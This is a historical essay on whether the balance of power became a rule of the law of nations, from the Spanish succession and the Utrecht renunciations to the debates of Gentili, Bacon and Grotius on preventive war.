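# The balance of power as a principle of European public law, from Utrecht to Vattel

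## The Spanish succession and how a rule of the law of nations was proved

The balance of power is a state of affairs in which no single power can dictate to the others, though they need not be equally strong. In 1713 the governments that made peace at Utrecht gave the balance as their reason for keeping the crowns of France and Spain separate. For the rest of the century, ministers and jurists disagreed about whether it was part of the law of nations, as the law between sovereign states was then called, or a policy that a government could follow or drop. The answer mattered because a legal right to preserve the balance might include a right to attack a state that was growing strong but had so far harmed nobody.

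### An inheritance too large for one heir

Charles II became king of Spain in 1665, aged three. He was sickly and had no children from his two marriages. Besides Spain, he ruled Naples, Sicily, Milan, the southern Netherlands (roughly today's Belgium), most of Central and South America, and the Philippines.

All this would pass by dynastic right, the claim to rule a territory by virtue of birth and family. *The Peace of Utrecht and the Balance of Power* (2014), an essay from Oxford University Press, describes such claims as a mixture of feudal, church and imperial law, inheritance, conquest and treaty. Most "states" of the time were several realms that shared a ruler. The rules of succession held these realms together, so setting the rules aside altered the constitution of the state.

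The Spanish crown could pass through women. One of Charles's sisters had married Louis XIV of France, head of the house of Bourbon, and the other had married Leopold I, the Holy Roman Emperor and head of the Austrian Habsburgs. Both husbands were also grandsons of an earlier Spanish king, so each family had a respectable claim. Neighbouring states foresaw that if either family took the whole inheritance, the result would be universal monarchy, meaning one ruler who dominated all Europe. Pamphleteers had long accused the Habsburgs of that ambition and now accused Louis of it.

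William III, king of England and the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, tried to settle the succession with Louis before Charles died. Bolingbroke, in *Letters on the Study and the Use of History*, thought that only three courses had been open after the previous French war ended in 1697: abandon the Spanish succession, strike a bargain with France over it, or prepare to fight. Parliament had cut the army in England to seven thousand men, which left the bargain as the remaining course. Bolingbroke helped to negotiate the peace of Utrecht and had his own reasons to approve of bargains with France, but he confessed, with some shame, that as a young member of parliament he had voted to censure this one.

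The first partition treaty, of 1698, gave most of the inheritance to a small boy, Joseph Ferdinand of Bavaria, who died a few months later. A London printer published the second, of March 1700, as *The Treaty Betwixt The Most Christian King, The King of Great Britain* and the States General, the Dutch governing assembly. Leopold's younger son, the Archduke Charles, would get Spain, its colonies and the southern Netherlands. Louis's heir, the Dauphin, would get Naples, Sicily, some ports on the Tuscan coast, the Basque province of Guipúzcoa and the duchy of Lorraine, whose duke would move to Milan.

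Nobody had consulted the Spaniards. Leopold had three months to accept his son's share, and he declined. In October 1700 Charles II made a will that left the whole monarchy to Philip of Anjou, Louis's grandson. If the French turned it down, the offer would pass in the end to the archduke. Charles died on 1 November.

Louis hesitated. Refusing the inheritance would put the archduke on the Spanish throne, but if William then helped to enforce the partition, France might gain its share without a war. Louis's diplomats argued that Leopold would fight in either case, and that the English and Dutch would not go to war for a treaty meant to prevent one. Louis accepted the inheritance for his grandson, who became Philip V of Spain on 16 November. Bolingbroke thought that William had little choice but to bargain, but that he "threw the Spaniards into the arms of France" by agreeing to divide their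 monarchy.

### The war and the second fear

England and the Dutch Republic both recognised Philip, but went to war because of what Louis did next. Early in 1701 he had the Parlement of Paris, the chief French law court, register Philip's right to the French throne, though Philip was only third in line. French troops entered Milan and replaced the Dutch garrisons in the fortresses of the southern Netherlands. In September, England, the Dutch and the emperor formed the Grand Alliance. Days later Louis acknowledged the son of the exiled James II as king of England, and by May 1702 all three allies had declared war.

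Ten years later, the satirist Jonathan Swift, in *The Conduct of the Allies* (1711), translated the eighth article of the alliance to remind readers what the war was for. The allies had promised to make no peace without a "sufficient provision" that France and Spain should never come under the same king. Swift pointed out that the article did not oblige them to drive Philip from Madrid. The English declaration of war had not complained of Philip's succession, and "No peace without Spain" became a slogan only later.

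Swift was right on this narrow point, but he was not a neutral witness. The edition of his *English Political Writings 1711–1714* explains that his job was to reconcile the public, and above all members of parliament, to peace talks that the ministry was holding with France without its allies' knowledge. The eighth article, which Swift cited on the ministry's behalf, opens with a promise to negotiate only together, and the ministry was breaking that promise.

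On 17 April 1711 the Emperor Joseph I, Leopold's elder son and successor, died without a son. His heir was his brother, the same Archduke Charles for whom the allies were trying to conquer Spain, and in October the German electors chose Charles as emperor. An allied victory would now have given one man Spain, its colonies, Austria, Hungary and the imperial crown. The allies also still feared a union of France and Spain under Philip, who had moved one place nearer the French throne when the Dauphin died three days before Joseph.

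Swift called the union of the empire and Spain "a dreadful consideration". He argued that the choice was between a Bourbon who would be king of Spain only and a Habsburg who would wear both crowns. The obvious objection was that the Austrian princes were indolent, badly financed, without a navy, and ruled lands too scattered to threaten anyone. Swift replied that Britain would have to ruin itself financially to win Spain for Charles, and would then be too poor to restrain even a large but badly run power. His argument is more a forecast about debt than an assessment of Austria, and it leaves out the chance that Philip might one day inherit France. Swift wrote the pamphlet on the ministers' behalf, so it is hard to tell from it how far Joseph's death changed their minds and how far it gave them a respectable reason for a peace they wanted anyway.

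The fear of an Austrian union predated 1711. Article IX of the partition treaty of 1700 barred anyone who was or became emperor from holding the archduke's share, and it barred any king or dauphin of France as well. On the title page of *The Felonious Treaty* (1711), Daniel Defoe promised to prove that William and all his confederates had always opposed such a union.

Britain made peace with France in April 1713 and with Spain in July. The emperor did not make peace until 1714. Philip kept Spain and its colonies and gave up his right to the French crown, while most of Spain's Italian and Belgian lands went to Austria. The two sides together had suffered more than a million casualties, counting the wounded and those who died of disease.

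### The senses of "balance"

People in these quarrels used "balance" in different senses, sometimes within a few pages. Swift reports that in 1701 opponents of the war calculated the effect of Spain, Cologne and Bavaria changing sides. The three had supplied the allies with about 60,000 men in the previous war. Those men would now fight for France, so the allies would start out 120,000 weaker "upon the balance". Here the word means relative strength, and better figures could correct the claim. *The Ballance of Power* (1711), a twopenny pamphlet, used the word in the same sense, and its alternative title advertised a comparison of the strength of the emperor and the French king.

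Swift also reports the case for war, which was that England could have no hope of "preserving the balance of Europe" with a Bourbon in Madrid. Here the balance is an aim, which may be wise or foolish but which a government can abandon without breaking an obligation. *The Ballance of Europe* (1711) also treats it as an aim, in examining the dangers of giving Spain to either claimant.

Treating the balance as law is a further step. In the Quadruple Alliance of 1718, which Heraldica's *The Treaties of Utrecht (1713)* reproduces, the parties declared that the only way to fix a durable balance was to make it an "established rule" that France and Spain should never be united. The rule was the separation of the two crowns, and the balance was its purpose. Much of the later dispute was about whether such a purpose could itself be binding.

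Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, complains that modern scholars conflate such uses, treating the balance as an analyst's tool and then reading it back into the speeches of statesmen who were using it to win arguments. He argues that the phrase became common enough for public controversy only in the mid-seventeenth century. His warning applies to lawyers too, who can easily move from "France is now stronger" to "we should resist France" and then to "we have a right to resist France" without the separate argument that each step needs.

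### Preventive and pre-emptive war

Swift opened his pamphlet with a list of motives for which a prince might justly go to war. At its head stands the wish "to check the overgrown power of some ambitious neighbour", and at its end comes defence against invasion. He added that writers on politics accepted all of them. (Several leading jurists did not.)

A preventive war is begun to stop an uncertain future threat from growing. England's war of 1702 was preventive so far as it aimed to stop a union of crowns that might never happen, though the French seizures of 1701 also gave England more immediate complaints. A pre-emptive war is begun to forestall an imminent attack. The usual modern example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about how close an Egyptian attack was.

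Pre-emptive and preventive war call for different evidence. A state that claims to be pre-empting an attack can point to troops, orders and dates, while one that fights preventively has to show what a neighbour will want, and be able to do, years from now. Swift saw this difficulty when he warned against running into certain ruin to escape an evil that might exist only "by a probable speculation", though the ruin he had in mind was national debt, not injustice to the neighbour.

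### Bright lines and standards

Lawyers distinguish a bright-line rule, which forbids a named and easily recognised event, from a standard, which uses general terms that someone must apply to each case. The partition treaty of 1700 has something close to both. Article IX is a bright-line rule that no one may hold the archduke's share together with the French or the imperial crown, whether he came by it through succession, will, marriage contract or gift. Article XIII is closer to a standard. It extends the guarantee to cover any prince among the beneficiaries who should begin "new Enterprises" against the settlement and so "aggrandise himself" at another's expense. The settlement provides a baseline, but someone still has to decide what counts as an enterprise and whose expense it was at.

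Rules and standards each have a weakness, and the Spanish succession exposed both. A rule misses whatever its drafters did not name. The war party of 1701 feared that Louis would govern Spain through his grandson while the two crowns stayed formally separate, and a ban on a shared king does not prevent that. The eighth article of the Grand Alliance, unlike the treaty of 1700, mentioned only France and Spain, so it did not cover the union of Spain with Austria that became a prospect in 1711. Swift appealed instead to the "wise principle" on which the article rested, and so turned a rule into a standard. A principle against excessive unions covers Austria, but it also covers any other combination that a frightened or ambitious government chooses to call excessive.

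The peacemakers of 1713 forbade a specific event, the union of the French and Spanish crowns. Emer de Vattel, the Swiss jurist whose 1758 treatise became the best-known discussion of the balance of power, instead offered a general standard that each state applies for itself.

### Proof without a court or a legislature

No parliament made law for the sovereigns of Europe and no court could summon them, so anyone who claimed that the balance was law had to say where the law came from. Vattel, in the "Preface" and "Preliminaries" of *The Law of Nations* (1758), classifies the law of nations by its source. The necessary law is natural law applied to states, which binds them in conscience and which they cannot change by agreement. Positive law comes from the will of nations and has three parts. Voluntary law rests on consent that must be presumed if independent states are to live together, conventional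 law on treaties, and customary law on tacit consent over long use. In practice, a lawyer had to rely on treaties, the record of what governments did and said, and the reasoning of jurists.

Treaties are the firmest evidence because they show in exact words what the parties undertook, but, as Vattel insists, they bind only those parties. For example, Spain had not signed the partition treaty, so Charles II broke no promise when he left his monarchy undivided in his will. France had signed it, and the Dutch listed the treaty's violation among their grounds for war. Establishing a treaty clause as general law requires more, such as the same clause in many treaties between many states. For the balance of power, that evidence is thin. Some international lawyers hold that Utrecht made the balance a founding principle of positive law, but the Oxford University Press essay notes that later treaties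 of the century seldom mention it, and then almost always in connection with a royal succession.

Vattel allows that a useful and reasonable custom, once general among the nations of a continent such as Europe, binds all of them until they expressly declare that they will no longer follow it, unless the custom is unjust. Custom is hard to tell from self-interest, because a state that attacks a strong neighbour might well have done so without any rule. The reasons it gives therefore matter as much as the attack, though governments choose reasons that will persuade. In Swift's summary of the 1702 declarations of war, the Dutch complained of broken tariff promises, expelled garrisons and French troops on every side, and the English complained of French usurpations and the insult over James's son. On that account, neither government rested its case solely on a right to stop France from growing.

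Jurists can show that a conclusion follows from premises, but not that any government accepted it, and Vattel himself laments that rulers care little for justice when they see an advantage. Their reasoning nonetheless counted for more as proof in 1758 than it would today. If part of the law of nations is natural law, a sound argument proves that part without the support of a treaty or precedent. But Vattel also held that each nation judges for itself what its duty requires, and that others have no right to give a final judgment on its quarrels. Even if a jurist proved a right to act against dangerous power to everyone's satisfaction, the frightened state would still decide which of its neighbours was dangerous.

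## Evidence from the treaty texts of 1713 and after

Lawyers who call the balance of power a rule of law usually cite Article II of the peace treaty that Spain and Britain made at Utrecht on 13 July 1713. Sashalmi (2015), in *The Novelty of the Utrecht Peace Settlement (1713)*, calls it the best example of the new diplomatic language. In the article's long opening sentence, the two monarchs recall that the war began because too close a conjunction of Spain and France endangered Europe's liberty and safety. In the same sentence, they state their aim of establishing the peace of Christendom "by an equal balance of power" and record that the kings of Spain and France have agreed to precautions so that the two kingdoms never come under one dominion and no one person ever becomes king of both.

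Only the third part contains a promise, in which Philip V agreed to stay off the French throne. He did not promise to keep Europe in balance, and the article does not explain how to do so. The drafters gave the balance as the reason for the agreement and added, in a parenthesis, that it is the best foundation for lasting friendship. Lawyers call such a passage a recital. It can help clarify how far a promise extends, but it does not normally create one.

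Queen Anne ordered a London edition of the treaty, *Treaty of peace and friendship* (1714), which has Latin, Spanish and English in columns. The Latin phrase is *justo potentiae aequilibrio*, and a French version has *juste équilibre de puissance*. *Friede durch Gleichgewicht der Macht*, by the German jurist Bilfinger (1950), prints both phrases. The English has "equal" for *justo*, which means right, due or proper.

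These words support different arguments. If the balance has to be equal, a government can count soldiers and revenues and announce that it has tipped, whereas a just balance requires somebody to decide first how much power each state is due. The drafters named neither a unit of measurement nor a judge in any of the languages. They can hardly have meant that all states should be equally strong, since the settlement left Savoy much weaker than neighbouring France.

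In another treaty of the same day, Philip ceded Sicily to Victor Amadeus II, Duke of Savoy, citing the repose and equilibrium of Europe among his reasons. (Bilfinger heads the extract "France and Savoy", but it is Philip who cedes Sicily in it.) So in 1713 rulers could cite the balance to justify a transfer of land as well as a rule about who might inherit a throne. Here too the balance was only a reason and imposed no further duty on anyone.

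Ministers also spoke of the balance when discussing plain policy. In February 1713 Bolingbroke wrote to the British negotiators that the queen wanted the balance in Italy "equally sustain'd". He added that the coming peace might put too much weight on one side, but the queen's government made the peace anyway.

### The documents inside Article VI

Britain and France had signed their treaty three months earlier, on 11 April. In their own words in Article VI, Anne and Louis XIV declare, without mentioning a balance, that "the security and liberties of Europe" could not bear a union of France and Spain under one king, and that solemn renunciations will prevent it. A renunciation is a sworn and registered act by which a prince gives up a right to inherit a throne, for himself and his heirs.

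Most of the article, however, consists of other documents that the drafters copied into it. *Treaty of Utrecht, 31 March-11 April 1713* reproduces them from a London collection of 1772. The first is a set of letters patent, or public royal orders, in which Louis accepts the renunciations. Next come the renunciations by Philip, his younger brother the duke of Berry, and Louis's nephew the duke of Orléans. The last is a set of letters patent from December 1700, in which Louis had reserved Philip's place in the French succession and which he now cancelled. All three princes appeal to a balance or an equilibrium, so the idea entered the April treaty through the documents copied into it, as the Oxford University Press essay points out.

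After the last of these documents, Anne and Louis declare that the renunciation shall always have the force of a "pragmatick, fundamental, and inviolable law". They go on to state what the law is: neither Philip nor any of his lineage shall ever seek the crown of France. This counts against any argument that they gave the same force to every sentence of the renunciation, including Philip's reasons.

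Louis also explains in his letters patent how the rule came about. The queen had made the renunciations her first condition for peace. Because Louis was reluctant, she agreed to offer Philip an alternative. He could keep his place in the French line if he gave up Spain and took smaller dominions instead, and if he later inherited France, part of those dominions would go to the French crown. Louis pressed his grandson to accept, but Philip refused to leave the Spaniards. On Louis's account, the British government would have tolerated a larger France, provided that it did not include Spain and its colonies.

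### Philip's renunciation

Philip signed his renunciation in Madrid on 5 November 1712. He began by stating the aim of securing the quiet of Europe "by an equal weight of power", and wrote that England had proposed the renunciations and insisted on them. He then invoked "the fundamental and perpetual maxim of the balance of power in Europe".

Philip also wrote that no party could alter this "federal equilibrium" (meaning one made by treaty) through a later contract, because it had become a fundamental constitution. "Fundamental" was the word for laws of succession and other laws that a king could not change at will. The parties to an ordinary treaty, by contrast, can change it whenever they all agree. Philip's statement is the strongest support in the settlement for the view that the balance was itself a rule.

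Philip draws a much narrower conclusion from the maxim. In his words, it "persuades and justifies" avoiding a union between France and Spain, and he names his own renunciation as the legal means of avoiding it. The unalterable constitution is an order of succession to the Spanish throne. He does not use the maxim to justify an attack by one state on another.

The rest of the document mostly closes off ways of escape, which the drafters evidently expected Philip or his heirs to look for. For the French succession, Philip and his descendants are to count as if they "had not been born". Their right passes to Berry, then to Orléans, then to the duke of Bourbon and the other French princes in order of birth. Philip rejects the letters patent of 1700. He gives up every legal remedy, especially the one for "enormous, and most enormous" prejudice, which descends from a Roman rule that let a party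 undo a grossly unequal bargain. He swears on the gospels that he will never ask for release from his oath, and he swears another oath that will still bind him if somebody releases him unasked.

### Weak states, strong states and Savoy

Berry's renunciation, which he signed at Marly on 24 November, comes closest to defining the balance. He explains it as keeping "a certain proportion" between the kingdoms, so that the weaker ones can unite to defend themselves against the stronger and can hold their own against equals. Berry thus assumes that some states will be stronger than others, and his test is whether a coalition of the rest could resist the strongest. Bilfinger reports a similar limit from the German lawyer Heinrich Triepel, who wrote in 1938 that no state and its followers should become so powerful that all the others together could not resist them.

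Berry writes of weaker states uniting for defence. A few words earlier, he writes that the forces of these kingdoms must not become formidable or arouse jealousy, and that the surest way to prevent this is "hindering them from extending themselves". In context, "these kingdoms" are the ones whose quarrel had caused the war, and the hindrance he goes on to describe is the exchange of renunciations. A government that wanted to attack a growing neighbour could, however, quote the phrase out of context to support its case.

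Orléans, who signed on 19 November, wrote about attacks on great powers. Without an equilibrium, he says, states either suffer from the weight of their own greatness, or "envy" leads their neighbours to form alliances, attack them and weaken them until they can no longer aspire to universal monarchy. He presents this as a common misfortune that the equilibrium will prevent, but does not claim that the neighbours have a right to attack.

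The three princes also excluded Austria from the Spanish throne. Philip argued that the Austrian lands together with Spain would be "formidable" even if their ruler were not emperor. Berry added that the powers between Austria and Spain would be surrounded. If Philip's line died out, Spain was to go to the duke of Savoy and then to other branches of his family.

The duke was to inherit because he descended from a daughter of Philip II, and Orléans called his right to Spain "indisputable". The princes therefore used the balance only to choose among people with a claim by birth. The Emperor Charles VI, the former archduke, had not signed any of these papers, so they could not extinguish his claim.

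### A war judged in advance

Philip then declared that if he or his descendants ever tried to seize France by force, the world should hold their war unlawful and unjust, even if they called it defensive. A war on behalf of the prince entitled to inherit in their place was to count as just. Berry and Orléans made matching declarations about Spain.

In most wars both sides claim to be in the right, but Philip, the king of Spain, had acknowledged in writing beforehand that he would be in the wrong if he tried to take the French throne. Few people could mistake the purpose of an army marching to put him on it. Because he also approved any war "in behalf of" the rightful heir, the heir's allies could claim to be fighting justly too. But they could rely on the clause only once somebody had tried to take the throne, so Spain's wealth and arms alone would give them no grounds for war under it.

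On 15 March 1713 the Parlement of Paris read, published and registered the renunciations together with Louis's letters patent. Louis ordered that the letters of 1700 be returned to him and that an extract from the new ones be entered in the margin of the register beside the old entry. Sashalmi notes that the treaty itself, unlike the French treaties of 1648, did not go to the Parlement for ratification. The judges therefore dealt only with the change in the French law of succession.

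Article VI ends with a guarantee, also printed by Heraldica, in which Anne and Louis promised neither to do nor to allow others to do anything that would deprive the renunciations of their full effect. They also promised to protect the renunciations "with joint Counsel and Forces". This is the closest the texts come to licensing early action. A promise not to allow something might cover steps taken before any army marches, for instance against a king of Spain who was quietly buying support in Paris. But the guarantee concerns only the separation of the two crowns, and it commits Britain and France to act together, which gives some protection against the fears or ambitions of either one.

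Louis also promised not to seek or accept any terms of trade with Spain and its colonies beyond those of Charles II's time, unless other nations received the same. The war party had long feared that Louis would run Spain through his grandson. The negotiators addressed that fear with a second specific rule, and again included no general rule against excessive influence. Britain accepted no matching limit in the article. In March 1713 Philip had approved a thirty-year contract for an English company to import enslaved Africans into Spanish America.

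### Precedent or example

Louis and Berry seem to disagree about whether the arrangement could serve as a model. In his letters patent, Louis set aside all French laws and customs that conflicted with the arrangement, but "for this purpose only and without being brought into Precedent". Berry wrote that the renunciations went through all the foreseeable cases of union "to serve, as an example for all such as may happen".

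Louis and Berry were addressing different worries. Louis was speaking to French judges. He had just overridden the order of succession to his own crown and did not want anyone to cite this as proof that a king could do so again. Berry was explaining how to read a list. No one could foresee every marriage and death that might bring the crowns together, so a reader should treat an unlisted case like the listed ones.

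Even if Berry's sentence is stretched from unions of France and Spain to any union of great crowns, it does not cover a state that grows through trade, good government or a larger army. Louis's proviso does not quite rule out the stretched reading, because it concerns French law.

### The French objection

Some Frenchmen thought such renunciations were void. Louis's foreign minister, the marquis de Torcy, had told Bolingbroke so in the spring of 1712. Torcy argued that under the fundamental laws of France, the nearest prince by birth succeeds because the law calls him. He does not owe the crown to a predecessor's will or to an edict, so no king can take it from him and he cannot give it away himself. Only God, Torcy said, could abolish this law. Bolingbroke replied that people in Britain believed a prince could give up his right voluntarily, and that the powers guaranteeing the treaty could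 justly support whoever gained by the renunciation.

The documents show why Torcy's argument was hard to dismiss. In the letters patent of 1700, Louis had preserved Philip's right to the French throne so that the matter might be "firm and lasting for ever". Twelve years later he revoked them in new letters patent that used the same formula. Earlier renunciations had not worked well either. Berry and Orléans confirmed the renunciations two Spanish princesses had made on marrying kings of France, but a grandson of one of those princesses was now king of Spain.

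If Torcy was right, Philip's renunciation could not change the law of France, but it could still have force between sovereigns. Philip had given his word, and Anne and Louis had promised to hold him to it, which is roughly the position Bolingbroke took. But if the allies had fought to keep Philip from the French throne, Frenchmen who accepted Torcy's view would have regarded him as their lawful king, and a clause calling his war unjust would have carried little weight with them.

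In 1713, only the survival of Louis XIV's young great-grandson prevented a dispute over whether Philip could inherit the French throne. The boy lived to reign as Louis XV and left descendants. According to Heraldica, the validity of Philip's renunciation would have become a practical question only in 1883, when the branch senior to Philip's died out. France was a republic by then, but people interested in the French monarchy still argue about whether the renunciation was valid.

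### From the Quadruple Alliance to Aix-la-Chapelle

Emperor Charles VI, who had not consented in 1713, accepted the Utrecht terms on both successions in the Quadruple Alliance of 1718, the treaty that contains the "established rule" against a union of the crowns. He renounced Spain and recognised Philip as its king. In return, Philip was to give up all claims to the emperor's possessions in Italy and the Netherlands. The parties also widened the ban slightly. At Utrecht the kings had agreed that one person should never hold both crowns, and the 1718 treaty adds that the crowns should never unite "in one and the same line".

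Philip joined only in 1720, after Britain and France had fought him. His new renunciation, which he signed on 22 June and which Heraldica prints in Spanish, has a broader statement of purpose than anything from 1712. He wrote that once the powers had settled an equilibrium and a "justa proporcion de fuerzas" (a just proportion of forces), many crowns could not come together on one head or in one line. He did not limit "many crowns" to France and Spain. Of all these texts, this one has the best claim to state a general principle, but that principle concerns royal inheritance.

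The renunciation of 1720 also contains a declaration about unjust war, though on a different subject from the one in 1712. Philip declares that any war he or his successors make to recover the lands he has given up will be illicit and unjust, and that a war the emperor or his heirs make against them "para defenderse", to defend themselves, will be just and permitted. The permission to fight is express here, and it goes to a ruler whose territory someone is trying to take. Spain and the emperor included this text in their treaty of Vienna in 1725, and in the same treaty guaranteed each other's laws of succession.

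The treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle ended the War of the Austrian Succession in 1748. In Article 3 the parties named Utrecht among the treaties that would "serve as a basis and foundation" of the peace, and renewed them all as if copied word for word, except where the new treaty changed them. The Utrecht language therefore remained in force. But the parties also renewed the Westphalian treaties of 1648, the peace treaties of 1678 and 1679, and that of 1697, so it is hard to see any special loyalty to the doctrine of the balance in the renewal. Later peacemakers repeated the formula in 1763 and 1783.

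### How much law the texts made

In *The Peace of Utrecht, the Balance of Power* (2014), the legal historian Randall Lesaffer finds that the balance originally had legal consequences only for preventing a union between France and Spain. Over the next four decades, governments based definite rights and duties on it only in connection with the Spanish and French successions and, later, some others. Meanwhile, it became a general maxim of diplomacy that the leading powers invoked when it suited them. Lesaffer still thinks the treaty wording mattered, because it gave the balance authority and made it a more persuasive argument.

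Others see Utrecht as a foundation. Ghervas (2017), in *Balance of power vs. perpetual peace paradigms of European order*, describes the balance as a legal principle that the treaty incorporated. Sashalmi stresses that the phrase had long been common among statesmen but first appeared in a peace treaty at Utrecht. The peacemakers of 1648 had not used it, although textbooks often credit them with founding a Europe of balanced sovereign states. He adds that later treaties kept referring to the balance, and that at Utrecht it overrode dynastic claims to territory and even to thrones.

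Sashalmi and Lesaffer may be counting different things when they disagree about how often later documents refer to the balance. A mention in a preamble supports Sashalmi, but Lesaffer's narrower claim concerns mentions that carried a right or a duty, so even many mentions in preambles would not refute it. The documents from 1718 to 1748 fit Lesaffer's account well.

Sashalmi is right that the treatment of dynastic claims had changed greatly. Philip stood next in the French line after the infant Dauphin, and foreign governments had removed him from the succession for the sake of Europe's peace. The Oxford University Press essay, which interprets the legal effects as narrowly as Lesaffer does, still calls this a change of the greatest order. But Sashalmi overstates the change when he speaks of the death of divine-right kingship. Louis wrote of sacrificing his grandson's right, and he would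 have had nothing to sacrifice if the right had lost its meaning. Sashalmi's other main example is Gibraltar, which Spain ceded without either side citing a historical claim to it. The treaty's article on Gibraltar does not mention the balance of power either.

Bilfinger took a third view, that the balance is a factual condition that law between independent states needs in order to work, and not itself law. He thought it belonged to political science, even though textbooks of international law had long included it. This view fits the recitals of 1713, where the balance appears as a state of affairs that the parties hope to bring about. It fits less well with Philip's "fundamental and perpetual maxim", which is part of a legal argument because it serves to justify setting aside a right of inheritance.

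### What the texts forbid

The treaties prohibit only a few things. Nobody may be king of both France and Spain, and after 1718 the two crowns may not unite in one line. Philip's descendants may not claim the French throne, and the French princes and the house of Austria may not claim the Spanish one. Nobody excluded from a throne may try to take it by force. If someone does, the rightful heir and his allies may fight, and Britain and France have promised to act together to keep the crowns separate.

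When the negotiators wanted to reduce a state's strength directly, they wrote a specific clause to do so. In Article IX of the Anglo-French treaty, Louis agreed to raze the fortifications of Dunkirk and fill in its harbour within five months, at his own expense, and never to rebuild them. A general right to act against growing power would have made such a clause less necessary, and would also have been awkward for Britain, which gained Hudson Bay, Nova Scotia and Newfoundland in the same treaty.

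The treatment of Austria is even harder to reconcile with such a right. Philip, Berry and Orléans all wrote that Austria would become "formidable" if it acquired Spain, and Vattel later wrote about formidable powers in general. The princes responded by excluding Austria from the Spanish succession. They did not claim that anyone could attack it for its strength, and the peace settlement of 1713 and 1714 left it with more territory than it had held before the war.

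## Jurists before Vattel on whether fear of a growing power justifies war

By the time of Utrecht, jurists had argued for more than a century over whether natural law allowed a state to attack a neighbour merely for growing strong. Suppose a king doubles his army from forty thousand men to eighty thousand, then inherits a province from a cousin by undisputed title. The province borders a weaker republic. The king has broken no treaty and threatened no one, and he explains that a longer frontier needs more troops. May the republic attack him while it still has a chance of winning?

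### Gentili and the freedom to be afraid

Alberico Gentili, an Italian lawyer who fled the Inquisition and settled in England, gave the most permissive answer. *Balance of Power and Freedom of the Seas* (2016) quotes the Earl of Leicester's 1580 letter recommending him to Oxford University as "an exile for religion". According to Classics of Strategy, Gentili wrote *De jure belli* (On the Law of War) during the English debates that the Spanish Armada prompted. The full version appeared in 1598.

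In book I, chapter 14, Gentili argues for what he calls defence on grounds of expediency, meaning war that a state makes because it fears it may be attacked. Panizza's *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli* (2005) contrasts this with the view of the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, for whom the only just cause of war was a harm already inflicted. Gentili, probably with Vitoria in mind, replied that a state that waits for the injury has to avenge it at its own peril, and that it should meet violence halfway if that is safer.

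An opponent could cite Roman law against Gentili, since some jurists held that fear justified action only when the danger was actual and evident. Gentili answered that definitions from private law do not suit so important a public question. He also cited Roman texts in his support, including Cicero's remark that every man should have the privilege of fearing what he chooses, and a line in the Digest, Justinian's collection of legal opinions, that nobody should dictate to another what he is to fear. On this view the right is self-judging, meaning that the state that holds it decides alone whether the conditions for using it are met.

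Gentili did try to specify whom it was legitimate to fear. He admitted that no general rule could define legitimate fear, but held that people should always oppose "powerful and ambitious chiefs", because such rulers are never satisfied and end by attacking everyone. His examples were the Turks and the Spaniards, whom he accused of plotting universal dominion. His model was Lorenzo de' Medici of Florence, who had kept the peace in Italy by keeping power there in balance. Gentili also borrowed a comparison from ancient physics, in which the elements hold together because none of them outdoes another. Panizza stresses that religion plays no part in the argument. That is true of the wording, but Gentili was a refugee from the Inquisition living in a country at war with Spain, so he also had reasons outside his theory for choosing Spain as an example.

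Gentili was inconsistent about what makes a power dangerous. The maxim requires ambition as well as power, but in the same chapter he quotes the saying that it is enough to be able to do harm. The saying would allow the republic to attack the king as soon as his army can hurt it, while the maxim would also require some sign of ambition, and an undisputed inheritance is a weak one. In practice the difference would hardly restrain the republic, since nobody else has the right to decide what it should fear.

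In chapter 6 of the same book, Gentili argues that both sides in a war can usually claim to be in the right, because people can seldom discover where true justice lies. So the king could justly resist even though the republic could justly attack. As Panizza reads him, only victory settles who had the better claim. Gentili therefore permits the attack without condemning the growing power, which makes his permission easier to grant but less useful for keeping the peace.

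Panizza calls the doctrine "pre-emptive self-defence", but most of it is preventive, since Gentili did not require proof that a Spanish attack was imminent.

### Bacon's just fear

Francis Bacon, the philosopher and former Lord Chancellor, set a slightly stricter test. In *Considerations Touching a War with Spain* (1624), which he wrote to encourage that war, he argued that a preventive war is truly defensive if it rests on a "just fear". Such a fear required a clear foresight of imminent danger, not light jealousies or worries about distant things. But Bacon relaxed this test once a state had plainly shown that it aimed at universal monarchy. Its neighbours, he wrote, need not wait for the first blow or accept the favour that the Cyclops offered Ulysses, which was to be eaten last.

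A year later, in the enlarged version of his essay "Of Empire", Bacon again rejected the view of some medieval theologians that a war is just only after an injury. He advised princes to keep watch so that no neighbour outgrew them by gaining territory or trade. He admired Henry VIII of England, Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who had answered one another's smallest gains with an alliance or, if necessary, a war.

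In the invented case, the republic would follow the essay's advice by looking for an ally as soon as the king took possession of his province. It is less clear whether it could go to war. Bacon praises the three monarchs for their vigilance, but does not say that each small gain by one gave the other two a right to fight. His test of just fear would require more than the army and the inheritance, such as a series of conquests or troops moving towards the border.

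### Grotius and moral certainty

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625. In book II, chapter 1, section 17, he denies that the law of nations allows a state to take up arms merely to weaken a growing power. In *Defense of Person and Property*, an abridged English version of the chapter, he calls the doctrine "repugnant to every principle of equity". Panizza points out that Gentili is the only opponent Grotius names in the margin.

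Grotius did not deny that governments consider their neighbours' growth, or that they are wise to, but he distinguished whether a war is expedient from whether it is just. If a state already has a just cause, its opponent's growing strength may be a good reason to fight now rather than later, but it cannot supply the cause. He also argued that human life never offers complete security, so against uncertain fears people must rely on divine providence and on precautions that do no wrong to others.

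These conclusions rest on Grotius's account of self-defence between individuals, in section 5 of the chapter. He requires the danger to be immediate, but allows some latitude in what counts as immediate. A person may strike first if an attacker grabs a weapon with the evident intention of killing him. But a person who discovers that someone is plotting to poison him may not kill the plotter, because knowing about the plot gives him time to go to the courts.

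The republic has no court to go to, so the comparison seems to fail where it matters most. Grotius responds in section 16 that sovereigns may punish wrongs as well as repel them, and can therefore act against a danger that is still some way off. The English versions differ on how far this goes. In the abridged one, suspicion of hostile intentions does not justify open war but "will authorise indirect hostility". In the fuller translation that Panizza quotes, the ruler acts indirectly by punishing a wrong that someone has begun but not completed. Under the second reading, the republic has no grounds to act until the king has begun a wrong.

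Grotius returned to the subject in book II, chapter 22, section 5, where he listed fear of a neighbour's strength among the unjust causes of war. The passage appears in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*. To justify war in self-defence, a state must be sure "with a moral Certainty" that the neighbour has both sufficient forces and a full intention to harm it. Moral certainty is the degree of certainty that practical matters allow, less than mathematical proof but much more than suspicion.

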